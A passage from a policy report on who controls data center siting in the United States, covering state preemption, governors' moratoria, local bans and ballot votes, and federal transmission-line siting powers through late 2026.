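West Virginia went furthest in overriding local opposition, and it acted before most voters had an opinion about data centers. House Bill 2014, which became law in April 2025, bars counties and cities from enforcing ordinances that restrict a data center the state has certified as "high impact". Half of the property tax from such a project goes toward cutting the state income tax, and the host county keeps only 30 percent, which leaves it with much less reason to want one.

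Pennsylvania legislators proposed milder measures. Development Docket's *Pennsylvania Faces Fight Over Who Controls Data Center Siting* (2026) lists three bills that Data & Society, a research institute, had identified as reducing municipal power:

- HB 502, part of Governor Josh Shapiro's energy plan, would create a state board to approve large energy projects.
- SB 939, a Republican bill, would set up a statewide "sandbox" for regulating data centers.
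- SB 991 would speed up permits for developers that meet federal environmental standards.

All three were still in committee in April 2026. That month the state House passed a bill for a model data center zoning ordinance. Critics said it could undermine local authority, although towns can normally change or ignore a model ordinance.

Templates matter in Pennsylvania because its courts generally require each municipality to allow every lawful use of land somewhere. If a township's code has no place for data centers, a developer can challenge the code and may win permission to build. Michigan has a similar rule, which helped the developer Related Digital get past a local refusal. In September 2025 the board of Saline Township, near Ann Arbor, refused to rezone farmland for the company's planned campus, which would draw more than a gigawatt. Related Digital sued, and within weeks the township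 settled and let the project go ahead. Developers in both states have this remedy under existing law, and a small township may not be able to afford the lawsuit.

Utah's legislature created a state agency, the Military Installation Development Authority, to develop land around military bases. County land-use ordinances do not apply inside the agency's project areas. The agency holds land-use authority there by default, so a county's main chance to object comes before an area is set up. The Stratos project, an enormous data center campus proposed for Box Elder County, went through this agency. The county's commissioners agreed to the arrangement despite loud opposition from residents.

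In *Legislation impacting Data Center expansion could be a focus*, Davis (2026) reported in November that data centers might be a priority when Tennessee's legislature reconvenes, and that a state council on artificial intelligence could help shape the debate.

### Fewer incentives, more restrictions

Until recently, states competed to attract data centers, mostly with tax breaks. Bernard (2026), in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, measured how quickly that changed. In the summer of 2025 he reviewed 308 bills from the previous few years and found that about 98 (32 percent) would have introduced or increased incentives. A year later he reviewed 473 bills from the 2026 legislatures and found that only about 54 (11 percent) offered incentives. Some of those were meant to reduce harm, for instance by encouraging data centers to use new nuclear plants. Almost 90 percent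 of the 2026 bills aimed to limit or investigate the problems data centers cause, or at least reflected less enthusiasm for data centers.

The method is rough. Bernard sorted the bills himself, and he tracks them for the Halt the Harm Network, an environmental justice group. His first set covers several years and his second a single round of sessions, some of which began in early 2025, so some bills may be in both. Any overlap would make the change look smaller than it was. Both sets also include bills in Congress. These problems could not plausibly explain a fall from 32 to 11 percent, especially since the number of incentive bills nearly halved while the total grew.

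The 47 measures that legislatures had enacted by the end of July 2026 followed the same pattern. Sixteen imposed new regulations, nine cut back existing incentives, and twelve involved studies or data collection. Only two increased incentives, and both dated from April 2025. Some legislators also proposed giving local governments more power, or requiring them to use the zoning power they had.

Bernard doubts that studies, modest regulations and smaller tax breaks will slow construction much. A lost tax break only makes a project more expensive, while a county's refusal stops it at that site.

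### Governors step in

#### New York and Oregon

On June 4, 2026, New York's legislature passed a one-year moratorium on state permits for new data centers with a peak demand of 20 megawatts or more. The vote was 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Both margins were large enough to override a veto, whereas the vote for the small cell bill that California's governor vetoed in 2017 fell well short of that.

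On July 14 Governor Kathy Hochul issued an executive order narrower than the bill. It pauses discretionary state environmental permits for data centers that can use 50 megawatts or more, until the state finishes a study of their effects on the grid, water, air and host communities. Hochul said the study would take about a year, but the order has no deadline, according to Foley's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). The order exempts facilities used mainly for manufacturing, medicine, education or research. It does not cover local permits, according to MeriTalk SLG's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year*. A town can still approve a project, but the developer may have to wait for the state before building.

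The order also cited the scale of demand. By May, requests to connect data centers to New York's grid totaled nearly 12 gigawatts, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). That is about a third of the state's record peak demand, although developers often request connections for projects they never build.

President Trump called New York's data center pause a "terrible decision" the next day and told the state to reverse it at once. Hochul refused within hours (Stan, 2026, *Trump calls New York's data centre pause a 'terrible decision'*).

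In September, Oregon Governor Tina Kotek stopped state agencies from granting new leases, easements or sales of state land for data centers until July 1, 2027 (Porter 2026, *Gov. Kotek pauses data center projects on state land until 2027*). In October she told regulators to pause environmental permits for data centers as well, and the industry criticized the decision (OPB 2026, *Gov. Kotek expands Oregon data center moratorium*).

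The city of Umatilla objected to the pause. It has more than 20 data center projects operating or under development, about a fifth of the state's total. Five of its six council members voted to declare a state of emergency over the "threat of widespread financial loss" and authorized the city manager to pursue legal remedies, according to Heatmap News' *A First-Of-Its-Kind State of Emergency* (2026). The concern was mostly future revenue, since city staff said current reserves were healthy, but the pause could complicate a bond for a new police station.

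#### Pennsylvania

Shapiro had supported data centers, and his energy plan included the state siting board. In May 2026 he announced voluntary standards for developers on energy costs, public engagement, jobs and the environment. The House passed legislation on the subject, but the Republican-controlled Senate did not act on it. On August 18 he made the standards binding by executive order, saying the Senate had left him "no other option", according to Columbia Gorge News (2026).

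*Executive Order 2026-05* (2026), from the Pennsylvania Governor's Office, applies to data centers with a peak demand above 25 megawatts. Developers who sign a binding agreement to meet the standards can have the Department of Environmental Protection review their applications one at a time as they arrive. The department still won't issue a permit until the developer shows that the project fits the local comprehensive plan and has every zoning and subdivision approval. For developers who don't sign, the department won't begin its review until they have those approvals and any water permits they need. The order also removes data centers from the state's fast-track program and bars state agencies from signing nondisclosure agreements about them.

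Townships already had most of the veto power that Columbia Gorge News said the order gave communities, because a developer could not build without zoning approval. Before the order, though, a developer could collect state permits first and arrive at the zoning hearing with most of the work done. Now a township's refusal also holds up the state permits. A township that illegally excludes data centers can still lose in court, because the order does not change state zoning law.

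The order has other limits. It covers only applications filed after August 18 and does not apply to related infrastructure that isn't a data center, according to a presentation by Robinson, a state environmental official, in *DEP Update*. It gives towns no right they could enforce in court, and a governor can rescind it. It also does not require developers to cover the infrastructure and service costs they create for their host counties, as the Maryland counties' association pointed out in Conduit Street's *Pennsylvania Data Center Order Puts Local Approval First* (2026).

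#### Maryland

Governor Wes Moore wanted to "supercharge" data centers in Maryland before he changed course (Willis and Wintrode, 2026, *Moore wanted to 'supercharge' Maryland data centers. Now he's changing course*). In August 2026 he told a conference of county officials that local governments should have the final say on each project. On September 23 he signed an order that sets up a standard review process, a task force and a public dashboard (CBS News, *Moore signs executive order establishing Maryland's data center policy*), but he did not call for a pause. He also said he would ask the legislature to repeal the sales tax exemption that the state gave data centers in 2020 (Ramirez, 2026, *Maryland governor signs executive order establishing new framework for data center development*).

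These measures differ most in what happens to a project when the town and the state disagree.

| State measure | Data centers covered | If the town refuses | If the town approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia law, April 2025 | Those the state certifies | Refusal has no effect | Project can proceed |
| New York order, July 2026 | 50 megawatts or more | Refusal stands | State environmental permits wait for a study |
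| Pennsylvania order, August 2026 | Above 25 megawatts | Refusal stands and blocks state permits | State can issue permits |
| Oregon directives, September and October 2026 | Those that need state land or state environmental permits | Refusal stands | Project waits for the state |
| Maryland order, September 2026 | New projects | Refusal stands | State applies a standard review |

Not every governor joined in. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium, and Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April 2026.

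### Local moratoria

Counties acted without waiting for their states. According to S&P Global, the Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank, counted 54 local data center moratoria in a report released on July 29, 2026, and found that at least 15 states had considered a statewide moratorium.

Montgomery County, Maryland, which had also fought the FCC over small cells, shows how quickly a pause can lengthen. In June its executive, Marc Elrich, announced a six-month halt on accepting and processing permit applications for new data centers (Montgomery County 2026). One council member then wanted a legislated pause of two years and another wanted six months, and on July 28 the council compromised on 18 months (The Banner 2026). The same day, it passed a zoning amendment that defines a data center as a building or group of buildings with a monthly electricity demand of at least 25 megawatts. Because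 the definition covers groups of buildings, a developer cannot avoid the moratorium by dividing a campus into smaller buildings.

Neighboring counties made similar choices. Prince George's County adopted a two-year moratorium on hyperscale projects (WTOP News, *Prince George's Co. extends pause on hyperscale data center development*, 2026). Anne Arundel County's council rejected an outright ban and voted unanimously for a 15-month moratorium that exempts expansions of existing sites (Gellman, *Anne Arundel County opts for 15-month data center moratorium over outright ban*, 2026).

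In Frederick County, Maryland, residents collected signatures to put the county's new data center zoning to a vote. The ordinance would have confined future projects to an area north of Adamstown. The state's Supreme Court ruled for the county and kept the question off the ballot, and the county executive, Jessica Fitzwater, responded with a new data center pause, as MeriTalk SLG reported. The petition had still shown county officials how many people objected.

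### What voters did

Reason's Christian Britschgi wrote that more people would rather live next to a steel mill than a data center. Poll answers like that have no direct consequences for the people who give them, and they depend on how the question is worded. Ballot measures are better evidence because many of them change the law.

Voters decided 41 local measures on November 3, and all but one of the results went against data centers (Bonatesta 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). Of the restrictive measures that passed, five were full bans and 12 were partial bans, such as bans on large data centers only. Three were six-month moratoria, all in Maine, where the governor had vetoed a statewide moratorium. The rest included two requirements for voter approval of big projects and two advisory votes. The measures that voters rejected included four rezonings in Wilmington,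 Ohio, that would have allowed data centers. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal for extra review of large developments.

The result is lopsided, but these towns are not a random sample. A town content with its data center would have had little reason to hold a vote. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy 2026) reports that 31 of the 38 measures in a September count had qualified through citizen petitions, which succeed where opponents are already organized. Bonatesta places 21 of the 41 measures in Ohio. Nine of the 41 were advisory and had no legal effect.

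The petitions led to the votes, but opponents still had to win them. Although data center developers had money to campaign with and could promise jobs and tax revenue, voters in ten states, some of them strongly Republican, turned them down. All six local measures decided earlier in the year had gone the same way. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, linked the results to worries about electricity bills, land use and local control.

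No state has yet held a statewide vote on restricting data centers. Supporters of an Ohio constitutional amendment to ban data centers above 25 megawatts fell short of the 413,487 signatures they needed by July 1 and are now aiming for November 2027. A Massachusetts proposal for 2028 would require two-thirds of local voters to approve a data center before it could get a local permit.

Ohio's legislature could try to remove the new local bans, as it did with local limits on small cells. State courts let a statute override a city's ordinance if the statute applies uniformly across Ohio. Legislators put the small cell measure in a bill about pet stores, but after 21 local votes in one day, they could hardly remove the new bans that quietly.

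### Why housing was different

Britschgi predicts that states will not override local opposition to data centers as they did for housing, because the incentives differ. Local governments have strong reasons to block new homes, while state legislators are more inclined to support growth. Moving housing decisions to the state has therefore let owners build backyard units and apartments on former commercial land in places that used to refuse them, though results vary by state.

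The record since he wrote on September 1 supports him, and how costs and benefits are divided helps explain why. New apartments bring traffic and construction to one neighborhood but lower rents across the region. A state legislator represents both groups and can side with the larger one. A data center also bothers its neighbors, but its host town can collect a lot of tax, while customers across the region share the cost of the electricity. According to the grid monitor's figures in Shapiro's order, data centers accounted for $29.4 billion, or 46 percent, of the costs in the last four auctions held by PJM, the regional grid operator. That is about $440 for each of the roughly 67 million people PJM serves, though businesses pay part of it.

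A state legislator therefore has a reason to be more hostile to a data center than the town that hosts it. In Oregon, for example, the governor stopped projects that Umatilla was counting on. Utilities could weaken the objection by charging data centers the full cost of the power and lines they need. Shapiro has ordered a state official to press for such charges, and even Republicans in Congress who support data centers have backed the idea.

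Many renters and young buyers also want more housing because they can't find a home they can afford, and some of them vote on that basis. Few voters have noticed a shortage of data centers. Construction unions and technology companies do want more of them, and Moore has had to weigh union support against demands from environmentalists and community groups. Unions and companies can win a tax exemption when the issue gets little attention, but their support is a poor substitute for that of voters once the issue is in the news.

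Britschgi's argument is weaker as a prediction about every state. West Virginia had already overridden its counties when he wrote, and Utah has a state agency that can do so. Public opinion also changed within about a year, so it could change again, particularly if electricity prices fall. Democrats won the Pennsylvania Senate and several other chambers in November, but that does not settle what states will do, because opposition crosses party lines. In Pennsylvania, a Democratic senator's planned bill for a three-year moratorium had two Republican co-sponsors by April.

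### Michigan's law on wind and solar

Michigan's law on wind and solar farms is a closer precedent than housing, because the state overrode rural townships that were refusing very large projects. Many townships had restricted wind and solar farms or imposed moratoria on them. In 2023, when Democrats controlled the legislature and the governor's office, they passed Public Act 233 over the objections of local governments. Since November 2024, developers of solar farms of at least 50 megawatts and wind farms of at least 100 megawatts have been able to seek approval from the Michigan Public Service Commission, which regulates utilities.

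A township still decides first if its ordinance is no stricter than the limits in the state law. For solar, these include a 300-foot setback from neighbors' homes and a noise cap. The township then has 120 days to decide. If it misses the deadline, or refuses a project that meets the state's limits, the developer can go to the commission, which must rule within a year. If the commission approves the project, the developer pays the host community $2,000 per megawatt, or $200,000 for a 100-megawatt solar farm.

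Michigan's process is more forceful than the federal rules on small cells. A carrier that a city has refused must persuade a judge, while a Michigan developer gets a new decision from a state agency that applies written standards. This option probably influences townships even when no developer uses it, since a township that wants to keep control has a reason to write an ordinance that developers can meet.

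Opponents began a petition to repeal the law but did not collect enough signatures for the 2024 ballot. Dozens of townships and counties then went to the state Court of Appeals, arguing that the commission had defined a compatible local ordinance so narrowly that developers could bypass most local boards. Republicans won the state House in 2024, but Democrats still held the Senate and the governor's office, so a repeal had little chance. Bonatesta reports that Democrats won the House back in November 2026. The law has outlasted the petition and the change of party in the House, which suggests that a state can override local opposition to large projects and keep the law in place.

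Similarly, New York's Office of Renewable Energy Siting can approve wind and solar farms despite local objections. The state has paused large data centers, but the two policies are consistent because solar farms help it meet the climate targets in state law and data centers make those targets harder to reach.

A legislature could apply most of Michigan's design to data centers, setting statewide limits on noise, water use and distance from homes, a deadline for the local board, an appeal to a state commission and a payment to the host community. Those limits would supply the replacement standards that federal law lacks. The political support would be harder to reproduce. Michigan's governor and legislative majority wanted wind and solar farms built to meet a state goal, and environmental groups lobbied for the law, but in most states such groups are now among the leading opponents of data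 centers.

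## Federal and state powers over transmission lines

Michigan's legislature gave a state commission final authority over large solar farms over its townships' objections. Most states gave a commission similar power over high-voltage lines decades ago, and in many of them its approval overrides local zoning, so a county that can refuse a data center often cannot refuse the power line that would supply it. States therefore hold most of the vetoes that stop power lines, and since 2005 Congress has tried to let a federal agency override them.

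### What a state commission decides

A company that wants to build a transmission line usually applies to the state commission that regulates electric utilities. It submits a route, an environmental study and evidence that the state needs the line. Landowners, towns and competitors can testify against the proposal. If the commission approves, state law normally lets the company use eminent domain, the power to take land for a public purpose in return for payment.

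Ohio bars cities and counties from requiring their own permits for a transmission line that the state's Power Siting Board has approved. In Virginia, the State Corporation Commission's approval counts as compliance with local zoning. Colorado lets the local government decide first, but a utility can appeal a refusal to the state commission, much as a solar developer can in Michigan.

Maryland's highest court held in *Howard County v. Potomac Electric Power Co.* (1990) that state law preempts county zoning of high-voltage lines. That ruling now affects a 67-mile, 500,000-volt line that the New Jersey company PSEG wants to build through Baltimore, Carroll and Frederick counties, partly because of demand from data centers in northern Virginia. County officials have opposed the line, but the state's Public Service Commission will decide whether it is built. Baltimore and Frederick counties have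 both paused data centers within their borders, but those pauses don't affect a line that serves data centers elsewhere.

A state commission can be as protective of its own residents as a town council. It has to judge whether a line benefits people in the state enough to justify the burden on them, and a line that only passes through may bring them towers but few benefits. Ostrow's point about towns also applies to states. Each state that refuses may be acting sensibly, but the region still ends up without the line.

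### Backstop siting

In the Energy Policy Act of 2005, Congress created backstop siting, the federal power to approve an interstate line when a state has refused it or failed to act. Two years earlier, a blackout had cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

The Energy Department (DOE) first had to study congestion on the grid and consult the affected states. It could then designate a congested area as a National Interest Electric Transmission Corridor, which allowed FERC, the federal energy regulator, to consider applications for lines inside the corridor. Designation did not approve any particular line.

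A developer still had to go to the state before FERC could help. FERC could act mainly when the state commission had "withheld approval for more than 1 year". It could also act if the state had no authority to approve lines, if the company could not apply because it served no customers there, or if the state attached conditions that made the line uneconomic. FERC then had to find that the line would reduce congestion and serve the public interest. A permit let the builder take private land through the courts, though not land that a state owned.

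#### One word in the statute

FERC took "withheld approval" to include a refusal. In *Piedmont Environmental Council v. FERC* (2009), the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and neighboring states, disagreed by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that withholding approval for more than a year means continuing to hold it back, whereas a commission that refuses an application in its third month has already made its decision. Under FERC's reading, a state could keep control of a line only by approving it, and the majority thought Congress would have used much plainer words to take that much power from the states. *Chevron* deference was still in force, but the majority did not defer to FERC because it found the wording clear.

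Judge William Traxler, who dissented on this point, found it odd that FERC could step in if a state approved a line on conditions that made it unworkable, but not if the state simply refused. A hostile commission could therefore easily keep the federal government out by refusing promptly. His reading seems closer to what Congress wanted, since a law meant to overcome state resistance makes little sense if it covers only slow or indirect resistance.

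#### The lost corridors

DOE designated two corridors in 2007. One covered a large area between New York and Virginia, and the other parts of southern California and western Arizona. The Ninth Circuit threw out both in *California Wilderness Coalition v. DOE* (2011).

The statute required DOE to consult affected states while preparing its congestion study. DOE instead published its work and invited comments, as it would have for any member of the public, and did not share the modeling data that states needed to check the study. The judges also faulted DOE for designating the corridors without studying the environmental effects. DOE could have corrected both mistakes and tried again, but it did not designate a replacement for either corridor.

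#### Repairs in 2021 and 2024

Congress reversed *Piedmont* in the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021. The amended law let FERC act when a state had denied an application, as well as when it had not decided within a year. DOE could also designate areas where it expected congestion, not just those already congested.

FERC wrote the procedures in Order No. 1977, issued in May 2024. It had proposed letting a developer begin the federal preparatory process while the state was still considering the application, but the final rule gave states a full year before federal work could start. The order also set a code of conduct for companies dealing with landowners. Both choices made the process more acceptable to states and landowners, but the one-year wait made it slower for developers.

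DOE had still not designated any transmission corridors when it published a preliminary list of ten on May 8, 2024 (DOE, *Initiation of Phase 2 of National Interest Electric Transmission Corridor Designation Process*, 2024). That December it kept three: one under Lake Erie to Canada, one in the Southwest that included parts of Colorado, and one across tribal lands in the northern plains (DOE, 2024).

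On August 12, 2026, Energy Secretary Chris Wright dropped all three proposed transmission corridors. DOE's *National Interest Electric Transmission Corridor Designation Process* cites public concern, a lack of broad support, the loss of federal loan money, and the fact that no developer had expressed interest in applying to FERC. In DOE's *Energy Secretary Announces Cancellation of Three Proposed National Interest Electric Transmission Corridors*, Wright said transmission policy should not disregard "the concerns of local communities".

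The lack of applicants is weak evidence that nobody wanted federal help, since no company could apply until a corridor existed. But utilities have a reason to avoid FERC, because the state commission they would be overriding also sets the prices they can charge. A utility that wins approval for a line over the commission's objections must still go before that commission in its next rate case, while an independent developer has less to lose.

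#### No line so far

FERC has never issued a permit under backstop siting. Southern California Edison came closest. Arizona's commission rejected the Arizona section of the company's proposed line from California in 2007, and the company began the preparatory process at FERC the next year. In 2009, after *Piedmont*, it gave up on that section.

The power might still have worked as a threat, since a commission that knows FERC can take over has a reason to decide on time. But the threat was hardly credible from 2011 to 2026, because there were no corridors.

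One developer got further with section 1222 of the 2005 act, which lets DOE join a private company in building lines in areas served by certain federal power agencies. Clean Line Energy Partners wanted to carry Oklahoma wind power about 700 miles to the Memphis area. Arkansas, which the line would cross, refused in 2011 to recognize the company as a utility. DOE agreed to take part in 2016, over the objections of Arkansas's members of Congress. That overcame the state's refusal, but the project still had no major customer. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal utility at the far end, never committed to buying the power, and DOE and Clean Line ended their agreement in 2018.

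### Gas pipelines

Congress went much further for interstate gas pipelines. Under the Natural Gas Act of 1938, a company applies to FERC, which decides whether the public needs the pipeline and approves the route. States do not get a year to rule on the route first, and FERC does not need their approval for it. Congress added eminent domain in 1947, partly because some states would not let companies take land for gas that was going to customers elsewhere. Arkansas took much the same view of Clean Line's power line more than sixty years later.

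History explains much of the difference. Gas had to travel from fields in Texas and Louisiana to distant cities, so the industry was interstate from early on. State commissions oversaw electric utilities, which mostly built power plants near their customers, and the states kept control of siting when utilities connected their grids.

A certificate from FERC overrides towns as well as states. In 2012 the town council of Myersville, Maryland, refused to let Dominion build a gas compressor station, but FERC approved it a few months later. Maryland's environment agency would not process the station's air permit without proof that it complied with local zoning. In 2013 a federal appeals court told the agency to process the application unless it could name a zoning rule that federal law had not preempted. Dominion built the station. Pennsylvania's governor now similarly holds up state permits for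 data centers until they have zoning approval, but developers there cannot use a federal certificate to get past this requirement because none exists for data centers.

The Supreme Court extended the pipeline power to state land in *PennEast Pipeline Co. v. New Jersey* (2021). FERC had approved a 116-mile pipeline from Pennsylvania to New Jersey, and the company sued to take 42 parcels in which New Jersey held an interest, most of them easements to preserve farmland or open space. New Jersey argued that a private company cannot sue a state without its consent. The Court held 5–4 that the states had consented when they joined the Union, because the federal government's power of eminent domain includes the power to delegate it to a private company. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote in dissent that Congress cannot use its commerce power to strip states of immunity from private suits, and that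 she found nothing in the founding record that treated eminent domain differently.

PennEast canceled the project three months later. New Jersey had not issued the water quality certificate that the federal Clean Water Act required, and PennEast still needed it after winning the land. So a state could still stop construction despite the strongest federal siting power in American energy law, because Congress had given states that power in a separate statute.

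### Grain Belt Express

Grain Belt Express is a proposed power line that would run about 800 miles from western Kansas through Missouri and Illinois to the Indiana border. Clean Line proposed it in 2010, originally to carry only wind power, and later sold it to Invenergy, a Chicago energy company. The line would carry up to 5,000 megawatts, enough for twenty data centers the size of the one planned in Trenton, Ohio.

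| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Indiana and Kansas approve their parts |
| July 2015 | Missouri's commission refuses, finding too little benefit to the state |
| November 2015 | Illinois's commission approves |
| August 2017 | Missouri refuses again because some counties have not consented to the line crossing their roads |
| March 2018 | An Illinois appeals court cancels that state's approval because Clean Line is not a public utility |
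| July 2018 | Missouri's Supreme Court overturns the 2017 refusal |
| March 2019 | Missouri approves |
| 2021 | Illinois's legislature changes the law to let such a company apply |
| March 2023 | Illinois approves again |
| August 2024 | The Illinois appeals court cancels the approval again, this time over the project's finances |
| November 2024 | DOE offers a conditional loan guarantee of up to $4.9 billion |
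| July 2025 | DOE cancels the offer |

Missouri's second refusal of the Grain Belt line shows how counties can block a project even when a state commission decides whether to approve it. A state appeals court had ruled, in a case about another line, that the commission could not approve a project until every county on the route had agreed to let it cross public roads. Most of the commissioners said they would otherwise have approved Grain Belt. The route crossed eight Missouri counties, so any one of them could have stopped a line through four states. Missouri's Supreme Court later held that the commission could decide without waiting for the counties.

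Landowners opposed to Grain Belt then turned to the Missouri legislature. A 2022 state law required developers using eminent domain for such lines to pay 150 percent of market value for farmland, but it applied only to later projects, not to Grain Belt.

Backstop siting would have helped at only some of these points. The 2015 refusal would not have triggered federal authority under *Piedmont*, even if DOE had designated a corridor. The 2018 Illinois ruling might have met the trigger for companies that cannot apply to a state, but DOE had not designated a corridor. DOE's preliminary list of May 2024 included a corridor along roughly this route, but DOE dropped that corridor seven months later. By then both state commissions had approved the line, and its troubles were in the Illinois courts and with its finances.

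The line's opponents object that farmers along the route would lose land to a private company and that, before Missouri was promised a larger share, most of the power was to go to other states. They also see a benefit in the delay, because the version that Missouri approved in October 2023 would deliver up to 2,500 megawatts there, five times the original amount. A quick federal permit in 2015 would have removed the pressure that produced that change.

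### FERC and the connection of large loads

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has more power over how a data center connects to the grid than over where it is built, but it had left most decisions about connections to utilities and states. On October 23, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright invoked a rarely used power to make FERC consider a national rule for "large loads", meaning users that draw more than 20 megawatts. He asked for final action by April 30, 2026.

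DOE's *Secretary of Energy's Direction that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission Initiate Rulemaking* (2025) bases its legal argument on an analogy with power plants. FERC standardized how large plants connect to transmission lines in 2003 because a utility that owned both plants and lines could favor its own plants by delaying competitors' connections. DOE argued that connecting a large customer is also part of transmission service, and that these connections directly affect the wholesale prices FERC regulates. It also cited *New York v. FERC* (2002), in which the Supreme Court said that FERC's authority over interstate transmission does not depend on whether the power goes to a reseller or a consumer.

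The weak point of DOE's proposal is that FERC had never claimed this authority, while states have long regulated how utilities serve their own customers. DOE tried to avoid intruding on state authority by covering only direct connections to transmission lines and disclaiming any control over retail sales or the siting of power plants. DOE also proposed studying data centers together with the plants that supply them. For example, a 500-megawatt data center beside a 600-megawatt plant might ask only for the right to send 100 megawatts to the grid, and engineers would then base their study on 100 megawatts.

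FERC acted seven weeks later and more cautiously than DOE had asked. On June 18, 2026, it ordered the six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify their rules for large loads or change them within 60 days. FERC told them to address how they study requests, who pays for new equipment, and what service to offer customers willing to cut their use when the grid is strained. It rejected a single national answer because the regions differ. Sorg and Paullin (2026), in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*, reported that the order fell short of the administration's wishes but put the operators on a "short leash". The law firm McGuireWoods noted that FERC kept the national rulemaking open, so it could still extend the policy to areas without a regional operator.

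In the orders, FERC did claim new federal authority. According to Van Ness Feldman's *FERC Acts on Large Load Integration* (2026), FERC asserted exclusive authority over the transmission service that utilities and other suppliers buy on behalf of large loads, including the studies and the cost of upgrading the network. It left states in charge of retail prices, who may sell power to a data center, and siting and construction decisions for the project itself. FERC also said the orders do not intrude on state authority to choose and permit power plants.

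Former FERC officials and lawyers mostly accepted that description. In Bloomberg Law's *Energy Regulator Staves Off Critique in New Data Center Orders*, energy lawyer Matthew Christiansen said legal questions were more likely to arise from the operators' own solutions. On October 9, FERC rejected most of the grid operator PJM's plan for connecting large loads, according to Utility Dive's *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (2026). The rejected parts included "bring your own new capacity" rules, under which large users would supply new generation.

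The major grid operators filed new proposals with FERC on November 16. PJM now wants to study new users and new power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

None of this changes local control over siting. Even if PJM finished its study of the Trenton project within a year, the voters' ban would still apply. The new lines and substations that a large user needs would still require state approval and, in some places, local approval. Faster connection could even cause zoning disputes sooner, because a developer with a firm date for its power has more reason to press a reluctant council.

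### The permitting law of December 2026

In the fall of 2026, Congress returned to transmission lines with the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA). Republican Senators Shelley Moore Capito and Mike Lee and Democratic Senators Martin Heinrich and Sheldon Whitehouse released the bill on September 30. Congress passed it on December 1, and President Trump signed it two days later (Portuondo, 2026, *Trump signs permitting bill into law*).

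The law broadly overhauls environmental reviews and permits for energy projects. Its transmission provisions grew out of the Energy Permitting Reform Act of 2024, which a Senate committee approved but the full Senate never voted on. That bill would have ended the need for a DOE corridor and let FERC itself decide whether a line served the national interest.

Chirag Lala, an analyst at the think tank Center for Public Enterprise, concluded in *The bipartisan permitting bill gets transmission right* (2026) that the new bill went beyond the 2024 one. By his account, the text that the senators released set criteria that developers must meet to obtain federal permits, and it let DOE designate regions for public financing. Corridors would then affect financing but no longer limit which lines FERC can consider. That would remove the step at which backstop siting failed in 2011 and again in August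 2026. DiGangi (2026) described the bill similarly in *BAAJA gives federal regulators ‘bigger hammer’ to break transmission blocks*.

A developer with a federal permit still needs somebody to pay for the line. The bill also set a federal framework for dividing the cost, which Representative Josh Harder, a California Democrat, told DiGangi was "by far probably the most important part". He hoped it would get states to work together instead of blaming each other. This is plausible, because if Missouri's customers had to pay for a line that mainly served Indiana and points east, their commission would have a strong reason to refuse it. A rule that charges those who benefit would weaken that reason. But regions often disagree about who benefits, so the argument may shift from where the line goes to who pays for it.

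Lala lists two other changes. Grid planners would have to plan lines between regions, which they had mostly avoided, and FERC would have to write rules protecting other customers from the extra costs that large loads create. The second change addresses one of the main complaints about data centers, but not where they are built.

St. John (2026), in *Transmission lines are the big winner of new permitting reform bill*, reported that traditional environmental groups fought the law, while many in the clean energy industry, who usually work with them, supported it. Both agreed that a shortage of high-voltage lines is the main obstacle to wind, solar and batteries, and even groups that opposed the law considered its transmission provisions vital.

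Both parties also had reasons to support transmission lines. Portuondo reported that Whitehouse wanted the law to produce more renewable energy, which Trump has not been keen to support, while the administration claimed that the law would unlock $1.5 trillion of energy investment. The two aims are compatible in a statute but may conflict when FERC decides on a particular line. Four months before Trump signed the law, his energy secretary called the earlier corridors part of a "climate-alarmist agenda".

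FERC now has to write procedures to implement the statute while it handles the grid operators' filings on large loads. In *What does BAAJA mean for FERC?*, McCarthy (2026) wrote that the agency's main question is how to prioritize this new work. After the 2021 amendment, FERC took two and a half years to issue Order No. 1977.

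## How much delay an override could remove

Faster approval of power lines could eventually shorten the wait for electricity, which holds up many data centers. Overriding local objections to a data center itself would remove a separate delay. How much sooner the data center opened would depend on how long those objections would have held it up and what else it was waiting for at the same time.

### Counts of blocked and delayed projects

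Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, publishes the largest totals of projects blocked or delayed by local opposition. It counted at least 48 projects worth $156 billion in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Its *Q1 2026* (2026) reports at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. It counted 45 worth $68 billion in the second quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

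These totals combine projects that were stopped for good with projects that were only delayed. Data Center Watch sells the project-level data that might separate them. The dollar values are what developers said they would invest, sometimes before they had financing or a customer. They are also imprecise, since Data Center Watch's *Data center opposition has consolidated* values the 2025 projects at $152 billion in one paragraph and at least $156 billion in another.

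Heatmap's *How the Tech Industry Is Responding to Data Center Backlash* counts cancellations separately and found at least 25 in 2025. There were six in 2024, and part of the increase came from a larger number of proposals, according to Bisnow's *'Playing Catch-Up'* (2026). As of January 2026, residents or activists were contesting 99 of 770 planned data centers. Heatmap also found that developers cancel about 40 percent of projects that face sustained opposition. Opposition may not have caused all of those cancellations, because a developer with weak finances is more likely to give up when neighbors object.

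The count with the clearest definitions comes from Gutierrez (2026), in *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers*, a report for the climate consultancy Carbon Direct. It covers data centers of at least 100 megawatts, or ones that developers said would serve AI, that local opposition stopped or stalled between January 2024 and mid-May 2026. It leaves out projects that failed for other reasons, such as trouble connecting to the grid. Gutierrez found 46 in 20 states:

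- Developers withdrew 20 before a vote.
- Another 14 had stalled because of a moratorium, a court order, an election that removed supportive officials, or an unfinished rezoning debate.
- Local governments formally refused seven.
- Developers withdrew three and revised them.
- Local governments banned three by changing their zoning.

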